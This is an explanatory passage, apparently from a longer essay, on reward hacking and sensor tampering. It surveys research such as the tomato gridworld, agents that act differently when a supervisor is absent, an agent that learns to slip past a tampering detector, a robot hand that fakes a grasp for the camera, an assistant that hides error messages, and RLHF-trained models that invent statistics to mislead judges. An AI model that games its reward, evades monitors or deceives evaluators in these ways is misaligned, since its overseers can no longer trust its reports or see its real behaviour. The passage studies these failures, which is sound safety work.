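Potentials cannot change which policy is best, but they help the agent learn by giving it information about future rewards sooner. Suppose the designer could set each state's potential to the best return available from that state. The best return under the shaped reward would then be zero from every state, as Klassen points out. Any mistake would show up immediately as a loss, so the agent would never have to look more than one step ahead.

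A designer can't know these values exactly before training an agent, but a rough estimate may be enough. Ng and colleagues tried this in a gridworld where each step gave a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8, and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the steps remaining by dividing the distance to the goal along the grid by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. In another grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential took account of how many it had collected. The flags are signs of progress, like the boat's targets, but the state recorded which ones the agent already had, so the agent could not earn the same bonus repeatedly.

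Wiewiora gives another explanation of the effect in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Q-learning and similar methods can keep their estimates, called Q-values, in a table that needs starting values. Wiewiora proved that a learner whose table starts from the potentials makes the same updates throughout training as a learner that starts without them and receives the shaping rewards. For a broad class of policies, the two learners' behaviour is also indistinguishable. A potential therefore acts as an initial guess that experience can correct, whereas the bonus for heading towards the goal stayed in the reward however much the bicycle agent learned.

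The theorem holds for any function Φ, so a designer can be wrong about the potential without changing the best policy. A bad guess can still slow learning. If the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal and a long wall stands in the way, the agent will be rewarded for running up against the wall, and it may take many episodes to unlearn that.

It is less certain how much a potential speeds up learning in larger problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that learning was only marginally faster. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to how strongly the designer weighted them. Some of this is to be expected from the theorem, because a multiple of a potential is still a potential, whereas doubling the plain bonus in Klassen's example would double the 3 gained on each lap. According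 to the same paper, most robotics work nonetheless relied on ordinary shaping.

### A wrong goal stays wrong

The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the base reward stays the same, but the base reward may itself be wrong. In the Lego task, the designer could add a potential that rises as the arm approaches the red block. The agent would find the block sooner and could not collect bonuses by waving the arm back and forth. But the returns for stacking and flipping would change by the same amount, so the agent would have as much reason to flip the block as before and might just learn to do it sooner.

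Only a different base reward would help. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The overturned block fails both tests. They add that a designer can easily miss one such condition, in which case the description would again fit outcomes nobody wanted. People who say "put the red block on the blue one" leave these conditions out because no listener would think of flipping the red block.

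The boat needs both repairs. If a potential measured progress around the course, circling in the lagoon would earn no net reward. But the race would also need a base reward for finishing, because a potential only preserves whatever policy is best under the base reward. The soccer robot is easier to fix if its designers already had a reward for playing well. With γ = 1, a potential of 1 while the robot is touching the ball and 0 otherwise would reward gaining possession, penalize losing it equally, and give vibrating no net reward.

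### How experts write rewards

The mistake made with the bicycle seems to have outlasted the theorem that Ng and colleagues published in 1999. In 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, examined how people actually wrote reward functions. Of the 24 expert practitioners in the survey, 92 percent had designed their most recent one by trial and error. In the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell the agent what they want, not how to do it. Booth and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto disregard this advice when they give one of the book's agents a bonus for exploration.

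They then watched 30 people recruited from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research, worked on its methods or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. It could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty. On every step, it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The participants wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

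A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every algorithm available to the participants could learn from it. Yet 97 percent of participants shaped their rewards, and 53 percent submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submission, rather than relying on a trained agent's performance, and checked whether it prevented hunger as well as the best policy for the simple reward did. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the submissions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47 percent did, so a designer who tested only the adjacent layout could have missed the failure.

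One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and not being thirsty was better than not being hungry. The participant then set the reward at 1 for neither, −1 for both, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever, which receives about 0.3 a step and has a true score of 0, even though the values seem sensible as a ranking of how pleasant each condition is. In the smaller of the two grids, the food could be nine steps away, and the agent would reach it without becoming thirsty only about 39 percent of the time. If it did become thirsty, it could not eat and would lose 1 on each step until it had gone back to drink. Quenched thirst is a sign of progress towards a meal, and the agent was rewarded for it on every step. If the same 0.3 had been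 used as a potential, the agent would have been rewarded for changing from thirsty to not thirsty and penalised for changing back.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to this way of thinking. In their study, 83 percent of participants made remarks that weighed how good each condition was, as though the reward were a grade for the present moment, while only about 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. The algorithm maximises the sum of rewards, so a modest reward that the agent can collect on every step may be worth more than a large one it has to travel to reach.

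Trial and error can also produce a reward that suits only the algorithm the designer tried it with. Booth and colleagues trained simple agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the true score the agents reached. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a ranking almost unrelated to the first, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the same order. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm.

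These results come from one toy world and an hour's work by people who were mostly students. A team with months to spare would presumably check its rewards more carefully, but very few real tasks have a correct reward that fits on one line. Knowing about the danger also did not always prevent the mistake. One participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet this participant submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for exactly that condition, and the best policy under it was to stay hungry when food and water were in opposite corners.

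## Agents that change what the sensor reports

The agents in the bicycle, soccer and boat cases had no way to interfere with their evaluators. A robot that works in front of a camera does have a way. The evaluator computes its reward from an observation, and the observation depends on the state:

$$o_t = g(s_t), \qquad \hat{R}_t = f(o_t)$$

For the cleaning robot, the state includes the dirt on the floor and whatever is covering the lens, and the robot can change both.

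Researchers often use the word "wireheading" for tampering with the observation. The term comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their pleasure centres through electrodes instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the word to mean interference with how a reward is computed or observed, and treats it as a subset of reward hacking.

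### An agent that writes its own observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an agent would do if it had complete control over its own input. They reasoned about theoretical agents rather than training real ones. Their agents are versions of AIXI, which considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected value. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it to reason about the limits of what any learner could do.

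Ring and Orseau's "delusion box" sits between the environment and the agent. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a program. The box applies the program to each observation from the environment, and the agent receives only the result. At first the program leaves observations unchanged. The agent does not start out knowing that the box exists, but they assume it has explored enough to believe this as confidently as their argument requires.

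A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P*r̄ + (1 − *P*), since even in a world without a box the reward cannot exceed 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

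$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

The agent has to be two-thirds sure of the box if honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, and about 91 percent sure if honest work earns 0.9, because the box can then add less reward.

Changing the agent's objective often doesn't stop it from using the box to program its own observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent earns utility once, when its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If three observations from the box would match the goal, but reaching it in the environment takes ten steps, the agent will use the box once it gives the box a probability above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns utility for guessing its next observation, programs the box to produce something easy to guess. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It earns utility from observations that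 rule out as many candidate environments as possible, and it can't learn about the world from output it programmed itself.

Leike and colleagues later cited this work as showing that any reinforcement-learning agent is vulnerable, but Ring and Orseau claimed less. They deliberately wrote "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), also notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. The reasoning about the reinforcement-learning agent is still hard to fault if one accepts its premises that the agent can plan perfectly and believes in the box. Trained agents meet neither premise. They have to find the box by chance and collect reward from it before training can reinforce its use.

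In the second half of the paper, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. An agent that already receives the maximum reward from its box can then lose reward only if its code is changed. Ring and Orseau argue, for a simplified case, that the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive with its code intact.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents in the AIXI family, includes a gridworld with a similar device. One tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that every reward it observes is about 10¹⁶, close to the largest whole number JavaScript handles safely. Capping the reward would rule out such values, but Amodei and colleagues point out that it would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to get the ordinary reward for a clean room. They also called for experiments with delusion boxes, and wrote that adding one to an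 existing environment is easy but that an environment whose own dynamics contain one would be more valuable.

### Tomatoes that look watered

In 2017, Leike and colleagues built a tomato-watering grid, added a way for the agent to change what it observes, and trained agents on it. The agent waters a plant by walking onto its tile. At every step, each watered tomato has a 3 percent chance of drying out, and the agent earns reward for the number of tomatoes that appear watered. One cell contains a bucket. While the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, every tomato looks watered, though the plants have not changed. A performance function hidden from the agent counts the tomatoes that really are watered.

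Suppose, as an invented example, that there are ten tomatoes and the agent can walk a circuit that waters each of them once every ten steps. On average about 8.75 tomatoes are wet, so the observed and true rewards both average about 8.75 per step. If the agent instead enters the bucket cell when all ten are wet and stays there for a 100-step episode, it observes a reward of 10 per step, about a seventh more than from watering. But half the tomatoes have dried after about 23 steps and nearly all by the end, so the true reward averages only about 3 per step, roughly two-thirds less than from watering.

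Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, A2C and Rainbow. A2C is a policy-gradient method that uses the advantage. Rainbow extends DQN, a form of Q-learning that replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. They trained each agent for a million steps, with 20 random starting points per grid, and dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs. Both agents reached high observed reward but scored poorly on the performance function, because they had learned to change their observations instead of watering the tomatoes.

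Unlike the delusion box, this is a real training result, and the behaviour required no planning and no idea of what a bucket is. It is weaker evidence of how readily agents find such tricks, because no grid in the suite is larger than ten cells by ten and Rainbow began training by moving entirely at random, so it was bound to walk into the bucket cell. Even so, Leike and colleagues needed a fair amount of tuning before the agents maximised the visible reward well.

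The suite's version of the boat race shows that agents can adopt a false success even when it earns no more reward than the real one. The boat gets a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so moving back and forth over one arrow earns as much as sailing round the track. Both agents moved back and forth instead of sailing round.

### A supervisor who is sometimes away

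An agent can also exploit an evaluator it cannot alter, if it can tell when the evaluator is switched off. In the absent-supervisor grid, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. A short route crosses a yellow tile, and a longer one avoids it. A coin toss at the start of each episode determines whether a supervisor is present, and the agent can observe the result. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the yellow tile only if the supervisor is present, but the performance function subtracts the 30 either way.

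Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. If the shortcut saves eight steps, for example, an agent that takes it gains 8 points in an unsupervised episode and loses 22 in a supervised one, so the observed reward favours a policy that checks for the supervisor first. Leike and colleagues compare this with the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

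An agent that could not tell whether the supervisor was there would face an average penalty of 15 for taking the shortcut, so it would go the long way round unless the shortcut saved more than 15 steps. Leike and colleagues mention this idea, describing a supervisor who makes random inspections, but in their grid the agent always knows whether the supervisor is there. Stepping on the yellow tile is penalized in half of all episodes, and the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid the tile in the other half.

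### A camera behind a block

Popular accounts of cameras and misbehaving robots often go back to *A toy model of the control problem*, a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong from September 2015. A robot on a small grid can push six blocks, and one corner has a hole. The designer wants one block in the hole, so the robot gets a total reward of 1 if any block is there when the task ends. Because of noise, each block in the hole has only a 0.99 chance of triggering the reward. With two blocks the chance is 0.9999, and with six it is 0.999999999999. If the penalty for each step is almost zero, the robot does slightly better by pushing in every block.

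A second program guards against this. It watches the bottom row of the grid through a camera and switches the robot off as soon as it detects a block in the hole. The robot's best plan is to push one block in front of the camera, push the other five into the hole, then go back and push in the first. The camera doesn't show a block in the hole until this last step. This plan raises the expected reward by less than 0.01.

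The camera in this example determines when the robot has to stop, whereas the cleaning robot's camera produces the reward. Obstructing its view gives the robot time to collect more reward. The reward was also wrong from the start, since it never penalised extra blocks. One commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a correct reward would have been easy to write, and another replied that the flaw kept the example simple enough to follow. A third suggested ending the task whenever something obstructs the camera's line of sight, which would fix this example but requires the designer to have thought of the trick.

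Armstrong did not train a robot for this post, but he remarked that a Q-learning agent could learn the same behaviour by trial and error, without any model of the camera. Two readers, Gwern and FeepingCreature, then programmed a version for a DQN agent, described in *DQN agent in toy control problem*. They lowered the reward probability to 0.8 because 0.99 made learning very slow. Their program also rewards each block separately, so six blocks earn 4.8 on average and one earns 0.8, which gives the agent a far larger incentive to block the camera than in Armstrong's version. They wrote that the agent "seems" to learn within 30,000 actions to push a block into the bottom row first, but they found it hard to tell what it was doing. *AI Risk Demos*, a later account of the same demonstration, reports more confidently that the agent learns to block the camera after perhaps 100,000 trials. Neither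 account gives a success rate, so this is weak evidence compared with the tomato result.

Armstrong's own animation, *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*, shows the results of a calculation, although the robot appears to be learning. He simplified the grid until a program could compute the value of every action in every position, working out one more step of consequences on each pass. With three steps of foresight, the robot crashes itself to reduce its penalties. With six, it pushes one box into the hole and the camera program turns the robot off, as the designer intended. The robot first blocks the camera at 17 steps of foresight, when it pushes in two boxes, and it carries out the full plan at 20. Somebody who tested it at ten would have seen only the intended behaviour. *AI Risk Demos* notes that a trial-and-error learner has to block the camera many times before it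 comes to prefer doing so, and someone could notice, whereas a planner could find the trick without ever having tried it.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

The tomato grid's designers had to program its bucket to falsify observations. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built REALab so that tampering would follow from the ordinary physics of the simulated world, which is close to what Amodei and colleagues had asked for. REALab is a platform for three-dimensional tasks, mostly about collecting apples. The reward reaches the agent only through a register, which is a physical object in the same room.

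The register is usually a pair of blocks, and the agent reads its reward from the distance between them along one axis. When the agent earns 1 for an apple, the feedback program places the second block one unit from the first block's original position. The agent can push, carry or throw either block. If it moves the second block, the reward reading is false until the program next places that block, but moving the first block falsifies every later reading because the program keeps measuring from the old position. If the agent shifts the first block five units in the direction that raises the reading, it gains an extra 5 on each later step, or 100 over 20 steps.

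*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) gives results for a task called Unlock Door. Small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reward in the register ever differed from the true reward by more than 10.

| How the agent received its reward | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
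|---|---|---|
| Through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Through the blocks, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Directly, so that the blocks had no effect | 6% | 14.8 |
| Directly, with a tampering detector | 2% | 14.4 |

The agent that read its reward from the blocks went straight to them, carried them off and ignored the apples. The agent in the third row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is a rate for accidents. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish deliberate tampering from a failure to maintain the measuring equipment. They recommend comparing an agent's rate with that of an agent that gains nothing by tampering.

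The detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering and normal behaviour. It reduced the reward when it judged tampering likely, and it ended the episode if its estimate went above 50 percent. When tested on an ordinary tampering agent it had not seen before, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46 percent of episodes. Testing the detector only on existing agents would not have revealed this weakness.

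Other kinds of feedback produced different behaviour in the same room. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator, whose actions it received through a register, gathered apples and left the blocks alone. Another received a score for each action and maximised only the current step's score. It collected apples until its route took it next to a register, then picked the register up and carried it around.

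The 78 percent figure depends on where the researchers placed the registers. When the registers were too far from the apples, agents did not explore enough to discover what moving the registers did, so Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance. They expect tampering to arise more naturally in many real applications, because the task and the feedback overlap. They give the example of a personal assistant whose job is to influence what its user reads and whose reward is that user's rating. However, they note that robotics laboratories often keep the machines that calculate reward out of the robot's reach. This protects the computer, but it cannot protect the view of a camera pointed at the area where the robot has to work.

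### A correct reward that is too hard to write

Although the agent can only partly observe its goal, Amodei and colleagues maintain that a correct reward always exists in principle, even when it may depend only on the agent's observations and actions. The construction is standard. From everything the agent has observed and done so far, compute a belief *b*, which gives the probability of each possible state. Then reward the agent with the true reward it can be expected to have earned:

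$$\tilde{R}_t = \sum_s b_t(s)\, \dot{R}(s)$$

If the belief is computed correctly, this reward has the same average as the true reward under any policy, so the same policies maximise both.

In the invented garden with ten tomatoes, such a reward would give the agent no reason to stay in the bucket. Outside the bucket, the agent can see which tomatoes are wet, and its reward is the number of wet ones. Inside, every image shows ten wet tomatoes whatever their condition, so a correct belief ignores the images. A tomato that was wet when the agent entered has a probability of 0.97 to the power *k* of still being wet *k* steps later. The reward would fall from 10 to about 7.4 after ten steps and 2.2 after fifty, and the agent would earn more by walking the circuit.

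To write this reward, the designer needs to know how fast tomatoes dry and what the bucket does. If the designer had never thought of the bucket, the formula would compute the belief from the false images and keep giving the full reward of 10. For an office, the formula would need to include the chance that somebody has spilled coffee in a room the robot left an hour ago, and every way a dirty floor can look clean in an image. Amodei and colleagues conclude that such rewards often involve complicated long-term dependencies and are prohibitively hard to use in practice.

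Theorists have tried to put the same idea inside the agent. Hibbard's answer to the delusion box was to define utility over the agent's model of its environment. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, state the difference for an imaginary chess-playing agent that could alter its own sensors. Write *B* for the agent's predictions. The two agents value an action *a* as follows:

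$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r, \qquad V_{\text{utility}}(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

Jamming the sensor at "win" raises the first value, because the agent correctly predicts a reading of 1. It doesn't raise the second, which depends only on the predicted board. But the designer has to write *u* as a function of the agent's internal description of the world, and if that description is encoded in a neural network, the designer may not know how to identify the won positions.

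Letting the agent learn *u* from its rewards does not by itself solve this problem. Everitt and Hutter show that an agent that treats each reading as the true value of the state ends up with exactly the same values as the reward maximiser. If it reads 1 after jamming the sensor, it concludes that states with a jammed sensor are worth 1. They prevent this by forbidding any action after which the agent's predicted readings would disagree with its beliefs about what the states are worth. This rules out jamming the sensor, because a jammed sensor is certain to read 1 whatever the position on the board. The proof assumes that the predicted readings match the agent's beliefs whenever nobody has touched the sensor, and Everitt and Hutter do not settle how a designer could reliably ensure that.

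### Are the grids unfair?

The agents in the tomato and supervisor grids never receive the performance function, so it can seem unreasonable to mark them down for ignoring it. Leike and colleagues raise this objection themselves, asking how an agent should know that the bucket cell only changes its view, when the cell might have turned on a sprinkler that waters every tomato at once.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" defends giving its agents faulty rewards because real designers will do so too, and because people want agents to follow the spirit of an objective, not the letter. It does not blame A2C or Rainbow, which have no mechanism for dealing with such problems. The paper also contrasts these grids with its robustness tests, where an agent that copes better with a changed environment earns more reward, so the reward encourages a solution. A faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct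 it.

The objection is sound as a defence of the agents, and the theorem about mirror worlds supports it. But the experiments test a way of training, which includes the reward somebody chose, and the tomato grid shows that this way of training leaves the tomatoes dry. Leike and colleagues suggest that better designs could rely on general heuristics, such as a preference for reversible actions, or on human advice, provided that nobody gives feedback on behaviour in the test grid itself. (Researchers reran the grids with language models in 2026.)

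Kumar and colleagues make the narrower criticism that the environment supplies the faulty reward in the 2017 grids, and that it is unclear how an agent trained to maximise one function should learn to maximise another. In REALab, the agent's designer chooses the feedback instead. The designer knows the true reward and may use demonstrations, ratings or any other feedback, but all of it has to reach the agent through objects it can move.

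## Human judges who see only a video

The overturned Lego block earned its reward because the formula left out a requirement that a person would have understood without being told. People can often recognise success at a task they could not define. Almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, for example, even though few could write a formula for a good one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on judgements of this kind, without a reward formula. The designer no longer has to write the reward, but the agent's training now depends on what the judge can see.

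### Choosing between clips

Nobody can sit beside an agent and score every step, because the agent may need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what a person would prefer, and trained the agent on its predictions. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
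2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person watches both and picks the better one, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
3. The reward model's parameters change so that its predictions fit the choices people have made so far.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, r̂(*o*, *a*), based on the agent's observation and action. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns these numbers into a prediction. The probability that a person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ² is

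$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Only the difference between the two totals matters. A clip whose total is 1 higher should win about 73 percent of the time, and one whose total is 3 higher about 95 percent. Chess players' Elo ratings work in much the same way. Training then reduces the following error, summed over all comparisons:

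$$-\mu \log \hat{P} - (1-\mu) \log (1-\hat{P})$$

Here μ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and ½ for a tie. For a tie, the error is smallest when P̂ is ½, which requires the two clips to have equal totals.

Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models, usually three, and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, because people make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. They collected new comparisons throughout training, because a reward model trained only on early behaviour can be badly wrong about what the agent does later.

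The method needed little human effort. With 700 comparisons per task, agents in simulated robotics came close to agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. About 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same work, adds that the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. At 1.5 seconds a clip, 900 pairs come to 45 minutes of footage, so the judges saw about 1 percent of what the agent did. The researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and thought the result much less elegant.

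For most of the standard tasks, contractors compared the clips, taking three to five seconds over an average pair. They were told to pick the clip in which better things happened and to consider only "events you actually witness in the clip". These instructions suit Pong, where everything important is on the screen, but work less well when something important is invisible. The standard robotics rewards, for example, penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because nobody can see torques in a video. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human choices, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips were too confusing to judge.

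### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's post also describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

Every point on a straight line from a camera's lens lands on the same spot in the image, so a hand touching an object and a hand hovering in front of it can cover the same part of the picture. The hand's apparent size is only a weak clue to its distance. If the object is 100 centimetres from the camera, a hand hovering at 80 centimetres looks 25 percent larger than one at the object. A judge who sees a two-second clip from one angle could easily miss that difference.

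A judge who cannot tell a clip of a real grasp from a clip of a hover will either declare a tie or pick each clip equally often. Either way, the reward model's error is smallest when it gives both clips the same total reward. The judge also prefers both to any clip in which the hand is off to one side, so the reward model learns to give a high reward to both grasping and hovering. In the paper's robotics tasks, the reward model received numbers such as positions and velocities, not the video. If OpenAI set up the grasping task in the same way, the reward model had the information to distinguish a hover from a grasp, but the judges' choices did not train it to do so.

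Since the two behaviours earn the same reward, the agent is likely to learn whichever is easier. Grasping the object requires reaching exactly the right depth and closing the fingers without knocking the object away, while hovering only requires getting the hand somewhere along the line of sight. Suppose that early in training, one in twenty attempts at grasping succeeds, but half the attempts at hovering do. If each success earns 1 and each failure 0, hovering averages 0.5 and grasping 0.05, so training mostly strengthens hovering. OpenAI does not describe how its agent learned the trick, so this account is a reconstruction, but it fits OpenAI's fix, which was to add thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators estimate depth.

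As with the covered lens, more data of the same kind would not have helped. The program would also have been unlikely to select more clips of hovering for people to label, because reward models trained on consistent labels tend to agree.

The hand has become a standard example, but the evidence for it is thin: a few sentences and an animation in OpenAI's post of 13 June 2017. Christiano and colleagues' paper does not mention a grasping task, even in its appendices. OpenAI does not report how many runs there were, how often the trick appeared or any test of the repair. The animation of the trick already contains the white lines, so it does not show that adding them solved the problem. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, said in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* that the results were so far limited to very simple environments.

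### What the judge assumes about the part nobody sees

A judge may see even less of a language model's work than of a robot's. An assistant can read web pages and run commands in the background while the user sees only its report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what an agent learns from a judge who sees only part of what happens. In its model, the judge forms a belief about the rest and prefers the attempt with the higher expected return under that belief.

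Write *G* for an attempt's true return and *G*_obs for the return the judge expects after seeing the evidence. Standard training on the judge's choices leads the agent to maximise the average of *G*_obs. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

*E*⁺ measures how much the judge overestimates an attempt, and *E*⁻ how much the judge underestimates it. Two definitions compare the policy that looks best to the judge with the policy that really is best. The policy that looks best shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimate and looks better to the judge than the truly best policy. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimate but also a lower true return. Neither definition depends on what the agent intends.

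Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same evidence, a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of these faults, provided that the truly best policy does not look equally good. A short calculation shows why. For any policy, with bars for averages,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

where *J* is the true expected return and *J*_obs the return the judge expects. Compared with the best policy, the trained one has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J*. The difference between the two averages on the right must therefore be larger, so the overestimate has risen, the underestimate has fallen, or both.

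One of their examples is an assistant that installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. The user sees only a log. The following numbers are invented. An installation attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, and a failure with an error message is worth −4. A failure without a message is worth −5, because the user has nothing to work from, and making no attempt is worth 0. When the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80 percent chance that it never tried, so the user values an empty log at −1.

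| What the agent does | True return | Return the user expects |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1 |

An agent trained on this user's choices learns to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the user overestimates each hidden failure by 4, or 2 on average, but doesn't overestimate an agent that shows its errors. A more suspicious user would prevent this only if they believed that an empty log means a hidden failure at least 80 percent of the time. At 80 percent, an empty log looks as bad to the user as an error message. In Lang and colleagues' own version, simulated agents changed their behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

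A user's suspicion can also do harm. Suppose that another installation always works silently and is worth 6 to the user, and that the agent can choose to print a long log, which lowers the value to the user by 1 because it takes time to read. If the user thinks silence means success with only 70 percent probability, a silent success looks worth 4.2, while a success with the log looks worth 5. The agent therefore learns to print the log, even though the silent installation is better for the user. This is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over the week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. If the user instead thinks silence means success with 90 percent probability, silence looks worth 5.4, which is more than the log's 5. But the agent can also produce silence by installing nothing, and if installing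 carries even a small risk of an error message, doing nothing looks better.

A judge who knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, would give correct feedback without watching anything. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but it suggests telling the training algorithm what the judge believes when evidence is missing. They tried this in four small simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The judges were simulated too, so the researchers knew their beliefs exactly. With real people, the white lines are a more practical remedy because they change what the judge sees.

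### Three minutes with a long story

Developers later applied this training method to language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested on people whether RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more correct.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. A human judge then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The judges could consult the story, but the stories average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far more than most people can read in that time. In the second task, the model wrote programs, and judges had ten minutes to assess each one and could run the code on their own test cases. The researchers recruited 35 judges for the questions and 10 students for the programs,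 and paid them more for correct decisions.

Training used three rewards. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 for passing two very simple tests and 0 otherwise, because the judges in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Approval, change in points | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
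|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis that reuses these results, contrasts the 9.4-point rise in approval with a 1.8-point fall in correctness. After the models were trained on judgements of arguments, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

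Wen and colleagues checked that the judges had not tried less hard. Judges assessing programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a judge cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so judges relied more on their own tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of these tests, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first.

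By contrast, training on actual correctness made the models more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The fault therefore probably lay in the rewards, not in reinforcement learning itself.

### The stories the model never read

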